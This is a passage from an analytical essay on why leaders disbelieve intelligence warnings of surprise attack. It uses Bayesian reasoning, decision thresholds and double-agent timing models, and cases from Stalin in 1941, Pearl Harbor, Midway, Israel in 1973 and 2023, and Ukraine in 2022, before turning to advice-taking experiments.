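The service gives 116 warnings, of which 18 are right, so after hearing one she should put the chance of attack at about 15.5 per cent. Even though the service catches nine attacks in ten, most of its warnings are false, because quiet months are much more common than attacks.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly:

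odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if an attack is coming than if it is not. Here it is 90 divided by 10, or 9. The prime minister's prior odds of an attack are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying these by 9 gives odds of 9 to 49, which is again a probability of 15.5 per cent.

The lower the prior probability of an attack, the stronger the evidence needed to make one likely. A country that has suffered two attacks in forty years has been attacked in about 0.1 per cent of weeks, so 0.1 per cent is a defensible prior for any particular week. Raising that to 5 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of about 53, and a single warning with a ratio of 9 raises it only to 0.9 per cent. But if the prior is zero, no evidence can raise it. The Israeli officers who saw "no chance" of a ground attack from Gaza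 in 2023 had set their prior close to zero.

People may also change their minds less than their own reading of the evidence implies. *A Theorem for Prediction*, by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which people read about an invented crisis and gave a likelihood ratio for each new event. When their ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically put the odds at only 2 to 1, and when the events implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they said about 6 to 1. Zlotnick thought intelligence officers had the same habit. If he was right, some disbelief comes from combining the evidence badly, even when people have judged each piece of it correctly.

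### Acting on an unlikely attack

A leader should respond when the following holds:

probability of attack > cost of responding ÷ loss that responding would avert

Zlotnick applies the same reasoning to a raffle ticket. A rational gambler pays no more than $7 for a ticket with a 70 per cent chance of winning $10.

Suppose that mobilising costs the prime minister 5 per cent of the loss it would avert if an attack came. She should mobilise whenever the chance of attack is above 5 per cent. After the warning it is 15.5 per cent, so she should mobilise even though she is right to think an attack unlikely. If mobilising costs 5 units and averts a loss of 100 when an attack comes, her 116 mobilisations over the 1,000 months cost 580 units and avert a loss of 1,800. In the model of Pearl Harbor, the same rule led to an alert for Oahu at a probability far below one per cent.

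A leader can disbelieve a warning and still have good reason to act on it. Zlotnick's test case shows how easily people miss this. In 1967 the CIA reworked the evidence on whether the Soviet Union would put strategic missiles in Cuba. The odds began at ten to one against as of January 1962, then moved to three to one against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. Zlotnick took the September figure as support for the official estimate published that month. It does support the view that missiles were unlikely, but a one-in-four chance of nuclear missiles near Florida would have justified a good deal of extra surveillance. The move to even odds deserves some caution, because the people who assigned the likelihood ratios knew the outcome.

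### What false alarms should change

If the prime minister's service warned in 30 per cent of quiet months, the likelihood ratio would fall to 3 and the probability of attack after a warning to about 5.8 per cent, which would barely justify mobilising. At 35 per cent, mobilising would no longer be worth it, and she would be right to ignore the service's warnings unless it gave her further evidence.

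But she has to estimate the false-alarm rate from experience, and a few false alarms are weaker evidence of it than people tend to think. Even the better service, with a 10 per cent rate, gives more than five false warnings for every true one. Its first three warnings would all be false about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for the worse service, which is only 1.4 times as often. A better test is how often the service stays silent when nothing is happening. By this standard, one alert like Israel's in the spring of 1973 was little reason to trust those who had called for it any less.

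Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, recommends detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, including how foreign advisers behave and whether more than one enemy country is mobilising at once. Good criteria of this kind would reduce the 10 per cent in the example, and would have helped in October 1973, when both signs were present.

An unreliable intelligence service can still be right, so a leader should not judge its reports by whether she likes their conclusion. Before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes an analyst who doubts a refugee's claim to have seen missiles because he doubts that the Soviet Union would be foolish enough to send them. He is using his conclusion to dismiss the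 evidence against it. Zlotnick avoids this by setting aside whether the report is true and asking how much more likely such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles were really coming than if they were not. The 200 earlier reports are a good reason to give a low answer. The analyst should not lower it further because he thinks the Soviets are too sensible to send missiles, since he has already counted that opinion in his prior probability.

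### Deception and repeated warnings

Suppose the prime minister thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone who wants her to mobilise controls the source and would send the warning whether or not the neighbour planned to attack. If an attack is coming, the chance of a warning is now 95 per cent, the average of 100 per cent with a deceiver and 90 per cent without one. If no attack is coming, it is 55 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.7, so a warning raises the probability of attack only from 2 to about 3.4 per cent, and she should not mobilise.

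This conclusion depends on how strongly she suspects a deceiver. If she thought a deceiver was only 10 per cent likely, the probability of attack would be about 9 per cent and she should mobilise. She should do so unless her suspicion exceeds about 29 per cent. A vague feeling that someone might be lying therefore does not justify ignoring the warning. She ought to be able to say who would gain from the lie and how they could have planted it.

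More warnings may not help, because they may not be independent. Warnings from two honest services that reached their conclusions independently would have a combined likelihood ratio of 81 and would raise the probability of attack to 62 per cent. If the second service is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 15.5 per cent. In the Cuban exercise, Zlotnick treated several reports of one event as a single piece of evidence, because otherwise the events that people talked about most would have counted for too much.

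If a single deceiver could be behind all the warnings, their number hardly matters. There is a 50 per cent chance that the deceiver exists, and in that case the warnings arrive even if no attack is coming. The chance of receiving them all in a quiet month is therefore at least 50 per cent, and the chance of receiving them if an attack is coming is at most 100 per cent. Their joint likelihood ratio is at most 2, so the probability of attack stays below 4 per cent whether she receives three warnings or eighty-seven.

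To raise her estimate further, she needs evidence that the suspected deceiver could not have produced. Suppose her own scouts see something that is nine times as likely before an attack as in a quiet month. Together with a single suspect warning, this would bring the probability of an attack to about 24 per cent. A leader who suspects deception should spend less time counting warnings and more time looking for such evidence.

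Doubt can be reasonable even if every report is true. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small one for weeks and then moves troops to the border. The threats have already shown that the large country is at least applying pressure, and a country that is only applying pressure also moves troops. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, even though everyone will regard the troops as a strong signal if an invasion follows. Many Europeans reasoned this way about Russia in early 2022.

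### Why a good record may not be enough

Even a source that has been right for years may deserve suspicion. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) explains why by considering someone who holds a means of surprise, such as a double agent whom the victim trusts. Using the agent to pass on an important lie will probably expose him, so his controller has to decide which occasion is worth that risk.

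Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, restate the model for cyber weapons and compare the choice to the use of a double agent. The controller sets a threshold T and uses the agent whenever the stakes, s, are at least that high. The agent's value to him is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G + wSV) + Pr(s < T) × wPV

G is the average gain from using the agent. P is the chance that the agent remains trusted for another year if he is not used, and S is the chance if he is used. w reduces the value of later gains, which are worth less than immediate ones, by 10 per cent a year in the examples.

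Suppose that P is 0.9 and S is 0.45, and that each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The controller should then use the agent once the stakes reach 3. If the possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same equation gives a threshold of 16. Axelrod and Iliev think international affairs are more like the second case, because the most important events matter far more than typical ones. The controller therefore has good reason to let his agent tell the truth until a great crisis comes.

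A double agent is almost as likely as an honest one to have an accurate record in small matters. Such a record shows that the agent has access, but it shows very little about whether he will be honest when a war is at stake. So leaders who become more suspicious of a trusted source in a major crisis are not necessarily paranoid.

Axelrod's model gives at least as much reason to distrust reassurance as to distrust warnings. A country planning an attack usually wants its victim to stay calm, so the most useful lie it can save an agent for is that no attack is coming. Axelrod also counts a sudden change in standard procedure as a means of surprise, and Egypt's exercises at the canal fit this well. He suggests that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large, and the model implies that the opponent may have behaved predictably until then so that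 it could surprise them at that point.

It is still unreasonable to distrust everyone. Axelrod mentions the sociologist Erving Goffman's remark that when the stakes are high enough, it can seem that nothing ought to be trusted, and replies that something has to be. A leader who rejects every report can still be deceived, because she then relies on her prior probability, which an enemy may have spent years shaping.

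### Responses that change the enemy's plans

The example has so far assumed that the neighbour's decision does not depend on what the prime minister does. In reality, her mobilising may persuade him to call off the attack, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm. If this happened with half of the attacks he planned, she would see an attack after only nine of the 18 correct warnings in the table, and would conclude that the service was right about 8 per cent of the time. If mobilising always deterred him, the service would seem never to have been right.

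She might then stop listening to the service because its warnings had worked so well. To judge the service fairly, she would have to find out afterwards what the neighbour had intended, from captured documents, defectors or the equipment he had brought to the border. Ikani objects to scoring every warning as a success or a failure partly because this overlooks warnings that left a country better prepared or reduced the damage without preventing the crisis.

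A public warning can also be an attempt to change the enemy's mind. In 1962 President Kennedy said several times that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick points out that an analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically would count these statements as evidence that missiles were coming, since Kennedy was more likely to make them if missiles were on the way. But Kennedy hoped the statements would make the missiles less likely.

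Responding to a warning can start the war it was meant to prevent. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two rational opponents' fears of being attacked could feed each other until the danger is greater than it was at the start. Stalin's fear of provoking Germany was of this kind, and the risk of provocation is a further disadvantage to weigh when deciding whether to respond.

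To include the risk of provoking a war, suppose the prime minister would lose 50 units if an attack met prepared forces and 150 if it caught them unprepared. After the warning that put the probability of attack at 15.5 per cent, mobilising reduces her expected loss by 10.5 units. That advantage disappears only if mobilising would start a war in about a quarter of the cases where the neighbour had not planned one. After the weaker warning, which left the probability at 5.8 per cent, mobilising reduces her expected loss by less than one unit, and a 1.6 per cent chance of provoking a war is enough to cancel that. Fear of provocation is therefore a good reason to hold back when the evidence is weak, but a much poorer one when it is strong. This fear also applies mainly to measures that the enemy can see and might mistake for an attack.

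### Waiting until there is no doubt

Military planners often divide warnings into ambiguous ones, which come as an enemy's preparations become visible, and unambiguous ones, which are supposed to come in the last days before a war. Copple reports a growing belief among American officials below the most senior ranks that an unambiguous warning will always arrive in time for final preparations. Copple thinks these officials are confusing unambiguous warning with certainty, and that they should plan to respond to ambiguous warnings, judging them by the enemy's posture and readiness for war.

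The example shows how much more evidence a leader needs if she demands certainty. Starting from a prior probability of 2 per cent, the prime minister needs a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to reach the 5 per cent at which mobilising makes sense, but 931 to be 95 per cent sure. Three independent warnings from honest services would not be enough to make her that sure.

An enemy can also keep a prime minister from becoming confident enough to mobilise. Copple argues that Egypt did not need to hide its whole plan in 1973, only to supply enough contrary evidence to stop Israel from calling up its reserves two days before the attack. The value of responding also falls as time runs out, so a prime minister may have less reason to mobilise than she had a week earlier, even if her evidence is better. Suppose mobilising costs 5 units and would have averted a loss of 100 a week ago, but would avert a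 loss of only 20 with a few hours left. The probability of attack needed to justify mobilising has then risen from 5 to 25 per cent.

Pearl Harbor fits Copple's argument less well than the 1973 attack does. Copple writes that Kimmel and Short waited for information that would remove the ambiguity, but both had believed the warning they received and acted on it. Leaders can also fail to respond to unambiguous warnings. Copple cites research that American intelligence gave such warnings before the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that leaders mostly failed to recognise them because they were pursuing other policies.

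Waiting is sometimes right, for example when a reconnaissance flight will settle the matter tomorrow and a day's delay would do little harm. Handel goes too far when he says that in case of doubt it is always safer to mobilise, even at very high cost. If the prime minister lost 20 units by mobilising, a 15.5 per cent chance of attack would not justify it. Handel was thinking especially of vulnerable states such as Israel, for which the possible loss is so large that his advice is usually correct.

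### Cheap precautions

A leader who has good reason not to mobilise may still have good reason to take smaller precautions. Suppose the prime minister can disperse her aircraft at a loss of 0.2 units, and that this would avert a loss of 20 if an attack came. Dispersal is then worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 1 per cent. She should do it even if she thinks a deceiver may be behind every warning she has received, since the probability of attack would still be about 3.4 per cent. She should have done it before the first warning, when the probability was 2 per cent. Only the leader whose estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent after one warning could reasonably leave the aircraft where they were.

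In the historical cases, it is fairer to ask whether leaders should have taken precautions despite their doubts than whether they should have believed the warnings. Stalin could have dispersed his aircraft, Zelenskyy could have moved a few brigades, and Israeli officers could have woken the soldiers on the Gaza border, all without first deciding that an attack was likely.

The test also depends less on exact figures, which no leader has. CIA analysts who applied Bayes' rule to the Middle East in the 1970s recorded many limitations and reservations in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, and found the study less satisfying than their others. Advisers may disagree for weeks over whether the chance of attack is 3 per cent or 15. They need to settle this before calling up the reserves, but not before dispersing the aircraft, because both figures are well above the 1 per cent that justifies dispersal.

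A leader can answer that a precaution against any one danger takes little effort, but that fifty of them together use up resources and exhaust officers. This was a real difficulty for Kimmel, who was short of patrol planes, but it is a poor defence of Stalin, who faced one overwhelming danger.

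## Comparing the cases, including warnings that were believed

Stalin and General Short both left aircraft where the enemy could easily destroy them. Stalin had rejected dozens of warnings, while Short had believed one and prepared for saboteurs.

| Case | How specific the warning was | Who disbelieved it | Governing assumption | Fear of deception | Cost of responding | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
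| Soviet Union, 1941 | Specific, with nearly the right date by mid-June | Stalin | Hitler would finish with Britain first and make demands before attacking | Strong | Might provoke Germany | Belief |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | War within days, but Hawaii not named | Nobody | Japan would strike in the western Pacific | Slight | Scarce patrol planes, lost training | Collection, recognition and transmission |
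| Israel, 1973 | Specific about place and plan, with no firm date until the last night | Zeira and Shalev, and Dayan in part | Egypt would not fight without long-range aircraft and Scuds | Slight | Lost work, blame for starting a war | Recognition and transmission, then belief |
| Ukraine and western Europe, 2022 | Specific about routes and targets | Zelenskyy, the French and German governments | Putin was too rational to try to conquer Ukraine | Moderate | Panic, money leaving the country | Belief |
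| Israel, 2023 | A detailed plan without a date | Intelligence officers and army commanders | Hamas was deterred and incapable of a large attack | Slight | Low for reinforcing the border | Recognition and transmission |

Only Stalin, Zelenskyy and some European leaders clearly heard a specific warning and rejected it. Meir relied on her experts' estimate, and she called up the reserves when Marwan's last message reached her. Netanyahu apparently never saw the Hamas plan. The table therefore gives only limited support to the idea that leaders dismiss accurate warnings, because in three of the five cases the main failure was something else.

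Leaders feared deception most in the two cases where they rejected the warnings outright. In both cases, many of the warnings came from foreign governments with interests of their own. This may be a coincidence, since Stalin was just as rude about his own agents.

### The trouble with studying only disasters

Every case in the table includes a governing assumption, but that alone does not show that such assumptions caused the surprises. Suppose nine in ten leaders hold a firm belief about the enemy, whether or not they are later surprised. A study of ten surprises would then find about nine firm beliefs, even if those beliefs played no part in the surprises. To find out why leaders disbelieve warnings, we have to compare those who dismissed them with those who believed them.

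*H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) discusses one of the few books to make this comparison. In his introduction, Jervis writes that almost all studies of intelligence failure have looked only at failures, and admits that he did the same while urging others not to.

Studying only disasters also hides how often disbelief is right. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) repeats a story about a researcher who served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues told him that war was coming. "I denied it each time," he supposedly said. "I was only wrong twice." A historian of surprise attack would study those two years and leave out all the years in which he was right.

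Successful warnings are harder to find than failed ones because they can leave little evidence. In May 1942 American codebreakers learned that Japan planned to refuel seaplanes from a submarine at French Frigate Shoals, west of Hawaii, and fly them over Oahu. The Navy sent ships to patrol the area. The submarine's captain found a ship anchored in the lagoon, returned two days later to find it still there, and gave up. The U.S. Department of Defense's *A Priceless Advantage*, a history of naval codebreaking by Frederick Parker, could reconstruct these events only because there were good records. Without them, the warning would have looked like a false alarm.

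### Midway, 1942

The same codebreakers predicted a much larger operation. Japan planned to seize Midway, an American atoll northwest of Hawaii, and destroy the American fleet when it responded. Commander Joseph Rochefort's unit in Hawaii could read only a small part of Japanese naval radio traffic, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025). Many of the messages mentioned a target called "AF". An American station in the Philippines had identified it in March as Midway.

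Admiral Chester Nimitz took over the Pacific Fleet after Pearl Harbor and kept Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Battle of Midway Still Teaches the Value of Intelligence Decisive Action*, Nimitz fully trusted Layton and Rochefort after they correctly predicted Japanese moves in the Coral Sea in early May. But on 12 May he thought the next target might be Oahu. By 16 May, after more intercepts, he and Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US fleet from Washington, almost completely agreed that it was Midway.

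Others in Washington disagreed. The Navy's war planners under Admiral Richmond Turner expected an offensive towards Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji, and some analysts thought AF might be Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast. Around 20 May, Turner told the head of the codebreaking section that analysts must assume Turner's view of one Japanese command was correct unless the files proved otherwise.

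Jasper Holmes, an officer in Rochefort's unit, suggested a trick to settle what AF meant. The Americans used an undersea cable to tell Midway's garrison to complain by unencrypted radio that it was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, and the Americans had read the report by 22 May. Parker originally wrote that no direct evidence of this episode existed. In response, Donald Showers, who had been at the next desk when Holmes proposed the trick, sent him an account, which Parker later published in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*. The trick ended the argument in Washington. Nimitz had needed it less, since he had told his carriers four days earlier to hurry back to Pearl Harbor.

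Nimitz had also exposed his belief to criticism. General Delos Emmons, the Army commander in Hawaii, thought the fleet should defend Oahu. Nimitz therefore assigned Captain James Steele to re-examine Rochefort's and Layton's evidence and argue against it at every opportunity. Steele never found enough to change Nimitz's mind. Nimitz also recognised that he could be wrong, writing that he had a fairly good idea of Japanese intentions "unless the enemy is using radio deception on a grand scale".

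On 27 May, Layton forecast that the Japanese carriers would attack on the morning of 4 June, and gave their bearing, distance and time of arrival. He recalled in his memoirs that Nimitz told him on 4 June that his forecast was off by five minutes, five degrees and five miles. *The Battle of Midway* (Munson, 2016) explains that this intelligence justified the "calculated risk" of sending three scarce carriers, one of them hastily repaired. The Americans sank all four of the attacking carriers.

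Nimitz had unusually good reasons to believe the warning. His advisers had recently been right about something he could check, much of their evidence came from the enemy's own messages, and the water trick could have proved them wrong. But the same intelligence did not persuade everyone. Emmons kept his doubts after Nimitz began sending him reports, though he apologised after the battle. Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the force defending Alaska, received detailed and largely accurate warnings of the attack there, but took them for Japanese deception and left them out of his plans.

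### Moscow, autumn 1941

Four months after the German invasion, Stalin used intelligence much better. He accepted reports that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia, moved large numbers of troops from the Far East to the German front, and stayed in Moscow. Uri Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott, whose book is the subject of the roundtable, think he had learned from June. He was slower to settle on an answer and more willing to take advice, and his advisers were less afraid of him. Dahl sees little evidence of learning beyond the fact that Stalin rejected intelligence the first time and listened the second. Jeffrey Friedman, another reviewer, points out that believing an attack won't happen is different from believing one will. The reports about Japan were also convenient, because they freed troops that Stalin badly needed. He took a real risk by believing them, but this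 doesn't show that he had become better at hearing bad news. His situation had also changed, since he no longer had to worry about provoking Hitler.

### The Iraq estimate, 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. President George W. Bush's administration had already been making the case against Iraq, so the warning was welcome. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of a later book by Betts, Dujmovic (2007) says the main problem with George Tenet's time as CIA director was his readiness to say yes when he should have said no. But the warning was also plausible. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden parts of its programmes from inspectors in the 1990s, and some governments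 that opposed the war suspected it still had something. Bar-Joseph partly blames too much reliance on technical collection and too few human sources. The case is therefore good evidence that leaders can accept a false warning that suits them, but weaker evidence that they accepted this one only because it suited them. Showing that would require comparing how hard they questioned this estimate with how hard they questioned unwelcome ones.

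### Does noise explain the difference?

Bar-Joseph argues that Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor has had too much influence on the theory of surprise. He says that in other cases two people faced much the same signals and noise and reached opposite conclusions. His examples are Stalin and Zhukov in 1941, Zeira and the signals intelligence chief Yoel Ben-Porat in 1973, and two American officers in Korea in 1950. Nimitz and Theobald would be another such pair.

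These pairs show that noise does not decide what people conclude, though it still matters, because clear evidence would have left sensible officers less room to disagree. There was also plenty of noise before Midway. Japan changed its call signs and sent false radio traffic, and Layton at one point confused the planned seaplane flight over Oahu with the main operation. The Americans coped because they could read some of Japan's plans, which they could not do before Pearl Harbor. Noise is a better explanation when the signals are weak, as they were before Pearl Harbor, than when they are explicit, as when an agent in the German Air Ministry reported that preparations were complete.

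### The leader's psychology

In *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017), Bar-Joseph and McDermott compare three pairs of cases, each pair from one war. Germany surprised Stalin in June 1941, but he used intelligence successfully in defending Moscow later that year. The Americans failed to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950, and then China's intervention that autumn. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel on 6 October 1973, but on the 12th Mossad officers got a warning of a new Egyptian offensive to Zamir during a meeting of Meir's inner circle, and the army was ready when the attack came. The book attributes the failures largely to individuals who had a strong need for closure or were narcissistic. Narcissism makes people sensitive to criticism and distrustful of others.

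The Korean War offers some of the best evidence for blaming individuals. When American troops captured Chinese soldiers, General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, insisted that they were Koreans. Once Chinese units had obviously entered Korea, he called them volunteers. Willoughby had made a similar mistake in April 1942, when he doubted the Navy's correct warning that Japan was preparing to attack Port Moresby in New Guinea. Two such errors eight years apart suggest that his own judgment was partly at fault.

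The reviewers in the roundtable praise the book but raise serious objections. Joshua Rovner asks what evidence would count against its theory. Paranoia explains why Stalin distrusted Churchill but not why he trusted Hitler, so the book adds that Stalin had been abused as a child and identified with aggressors. His vanity should have misled him again before the battle of Moscow, so the book adds that he now feared another hasty mistake. Rovner notes that the theory would have explained a second failure more easily. Siman-Tov makes the same complaint about Bar-Joseph's later book.

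Keren Yarhi-Milo observes that the decisive person is a head of state in one case and an intelligence chief in another, and that the book gives no way to identify that person in advance. Friedman adds that MacArthur bore little responsibility for the surprise in June 1950, so he had no mistake of his own to learn from.

McDermott accepts many of these limits and replies that personality works together with other causes. She is most interested in Rovner's own suggestion, "victory fever". Stalin was proud of his pact with Hitler, MacArthur had just made a brilliant landing at Inchon, and Zeira had been right in the spring. Israel's belief that it had beaten Hamas in 2021 also fits this pattern, but Zelenskyy had no such earlier victory.

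McDermott also cites a survey in which about 6 per cent of Americans had narcissistic personality disorder at some point in their lives, and research suggesting that the trait is more common in politics. If so, it should also be fairly common among leaders who heed warnings, but nobody has counted how many of them have it. A theory about individual leaders' personalities is least useful for explaining 2022, when officials in Kyiv, Paris, Berlin and Warsaw all made much the same mistake.

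### Organisation and incentives

Genevieve Lester, another reviewer, thinks the behaviour of a powerful person's staff is easier to generalise from than the leader's personality. Staff officers please their superior because those who don't may lose their posts. This describes Golikov and Willoughby well, and to a lesser extent the officials around Zelenskyy.

Midway is a useful test because the formal organisation there was bad. Rochefort's job was to send his data to Washington, where another section would combine it with other intelligence and pass it to commanders. He bypassed this arrangement, as Sarah Pruitt recounts for History.com. If he had followed it, Nimitz would have depended on an office where people thought AF might be Samoa. The Mossad officers of 12 October also went around the normal channels, whereas Lieutenant Siman-Tov's papers in 1973 and the Hamas attack plan in 2022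 never got past the hierarchy.

Having few people between the person who understands the evidence and the person who decides therefore seems to help. It wasn't enough in 2022, when the CIA director flew to Kyiv and warned the Ukrainian president in person. Organisation is a better explanation for warnings that fail to reach leaders than for warnings that leaders reject.

### Political interest

Stein's argument that political priorities decide which estimates leaders challenge can also apply outside Netanyahu's coalition. Stalin wanted time to rebuild his army, Zelenskyy wanted to protect the economy, and Bush's officials wanted a case against Iraq. Emmons, who was responsible for defending Oahu, thought the threat was to Oahu. Nimitz was already at war and had to deploy his carriers somewhere, so the warning didn't disrupt any policy of his.

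Unlike noise or personality, this explanation fits both the warnings that leaders rejected and the ones they believed, but it has exceptions. Poland feared Russia and had good reason to welcome a warning about it, yet until two weeks before the invasion, Polish intelligence doubted that Russia would attack Kyiv. The American commanders in Hawaii gained nothing by overlooking the danger of an air raid. Political interest also does little to explain why Zeira's analysts misread Egypt, since Israel needed an accurate warning from them above all.

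"Interest" can also explain almost any dismissal after the fact. Acting on almost any warning would mean giving something up, so someone looking back can nearly always find a motive for rejecting it. The explanation is stronger when the motive was on record before the warning arrived, as with Stalin's wish to avoid war.

### Warnings in wartime

Another weakness of the comparison is that Midway, Moscow and the Israeli success of 12 October all came during a war. Bar-Joseph notes that the victim was unprepared in every case he knows of where an attack started a war, but that victims were often ready for later attacks.

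Once a war begins, intelligence services get more money and attention, and mobilising can no longer start the war. The prior probability of attack is also much higher. The warning that raised the prime minister's estimate from 2 to 15.5 per cent would have raised it to 90 per cent if she had started at 50, as she might in the middle of a war. So even if Nimitz was no more open-minded than Zelenskyy, he could have found his warning much easier to believe.

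The case of Ukraine offers the best peacetime comparison, because the American and British governments believed the warnings and the Ukrainian and French governments did not. However, the American and British governments had fuller access to the sources, and neither expected to be invaded.

### What "receptive" means

Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, also compares failures with successes. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he finds that success requires precise intelligence about the particular attack and decision-makers who are willing to listen and act. START, an American research consortium on terrorism, says this finding challenges the usual view that officials need more imagination or better analysis.

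The first requirement is easy to test, because anyone can check whether a warning gives a place, a date or a method. It also helps to explain Pearl Harbor. The second is harder to test. If the only evidence that Nimitz was receptive is that he accepted the warning, his receptiveness can't explain why he accepted it.

According to Jamie Sculerati's review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl concludes that intelligence was available, analysed and presented before both Pearl Harbor and Midway, and that the main difference was whether commanders were receptive. This puts too much of the blame for Pearl Harbor on the commanders. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* notes that Kimmel's analysts could not tell him where the Japanese carriers were. Six months later, Layton could tell Nimitz where they would be. McDermott and Bar-Joseph's *Pearl Harbor and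 Midway* (2016) attributes the success at Midway to Rochefort convincing Nimitz that he could trust the analysis. That is true but incomplete, because Rochefort also had much stronger evidence than Kimmel's analysts had.

"Receptive" is still a useful term if it describes what a leader does before anyone knows the outcome. Nimitz let an officer argue against his conclusion and approved a test that might have refuted it. Zeira left his listening devices switched off, and Stalin asked who the agent was but not how to check the report. An investigator could record such behaviour in advance and then see whether it predicts which leaders are surprised. Nobody seems to have done this for many cases.

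The kind of decision-maker may matter too. Sculerati suggests that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police officers who receive warnings of terrorism are trying to build a case for court and may set such information aside. Another review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* objects that Dahl treats his other cases briefly and leaves out whether Israel's leaders were receptive in 1973. The omission is awkward because Meir was willing to listen, but her intelligence service reassured her.

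### Betts on why failures are inevitable

Betts agrees that leaders cause most major failures, but he doubts that reform can prevent them, because evidence will always be ambiguous, judgments will always be uncertain, and reforms tend to decay. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* he argues that the usual remedies either are impractical, because leaders have too little time, or create new problems while solving old ones.

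Devil's advocacy can become a ritual, and a good devil's advocate might talk a leader out of a correct belief, as Steele could have done at Midway. Worst-case planning reduces the risk of missing an attack but produces more false alarms and expensive precautions, and some of those precautions may alarm the enemy. American intelligence failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001, and a year later it reported that Iraq had weapons that did not exist. Fear of missing another threat may have contributed to the second mistake.

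Rival teams of analysts have a different drawback. Betts points out that if they have equal skill and resources, they strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones, and a leader who is not an expert must choose between experts who disagree. Zelenskyy faced this choice when the Americans disagreed with the French and Germans. Reading both sides also takes time. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he could not read everything relevant to his work.

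Correcting one failure can make the opposite failure more likely. Before the 1973 war, officials disregarded warning signs because they contradicted the finished estimates. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected the analysis. Requiring leaders to read more raw reports would have helped in 1973 but made the 1974 failure worse. Betts also lists reforms proposed for Israel after 1973, such as an intelligence adviser for the prime minister and a central unit for estimates. The United States already had a counterpart to each, yet its intelligence also failed in 1973.

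Bar-Joseph and McDermott reply that governments should screen and train senior intelligence officers rather than reorganise their agencies. Their proposal depends on spotting dangerous personalities beforehand, which their critics doubt is possible. Betts still proposes remedies. Dujmovic reports that, in a later book, Betts suggests having a generalist known for exceptional thinking argue in every major estimate that the enemy may do something new. Betts also urges intelligence officers to present unwelcome news so forcefully that leaders cannot ignore it.

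Betts is right that some surprise attacks will succeed with or without reform, but his argument also has a gap. It shows that remedies have drawbacks, but a remedy that creates new errors can still be worth adopting. For the prime minister, who could spend 5 units on mobilising to avert a loss of 100, catching one more attack saves 95 units, which is what 19 false alarms cost. A reform that catches one more attack is therefore worthwhile if it adds ten false alarms, but not if it adds thirty.

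The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. If the prime minister only disperses her aircraft, she loses 0.2 units each time and averts a loss of 20 when an attack comes. She is then no worse off with up to 99 false alarms for each further attack she catches. This makes worst-case analysis much easier to defend, provided that it leads to dispersal and not to mobilisation every time.

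## Experiments on advice that contradicts the person advised

Nobody can rerun 1941 with a different warning or a different Stalin. Psychologists can do something similar on a small scale by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and asking again. They measure the influence of the advice by its weight:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

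*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives a sample question about the year the Suez Canal opened. If a student answers 1905, learns that another student said 1830, and changes her answer to 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the other student's answer, so the weight of advice is 0.27. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

The canal opened in 1869. The student's first answer was 36 years too late and her adviser's was 39 years too early, so the midpoint would have been only a year and a half too early. Averaging often helps because two people's errors partly cancel, so a weight of about 0.5 is a sensible standard when neither person knows more than the other.

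### How far people move

People usually move less than that. In the experiments in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice but still favoured their own estimates over both, even when they saw the correct answer after each question and could track how accurate their advisers were. Yaniv and Kleinberger also argue that people fear the harm from bad advice more than they value the benefit of good advice. This would make it hard to build a reputation for good judgment, as the people who raised the Israeli alert in spring 1973 found.

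Participants in Yaniv's later experiments got no such feedback. In the first, 30 students dated 15 historical events, saw another student's estimate for each, and answered again for a small bonus. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had an average below 0.5. Still, the advice reduced their average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that giving it the best average weight would have improved their answers only slightly more, so most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all.

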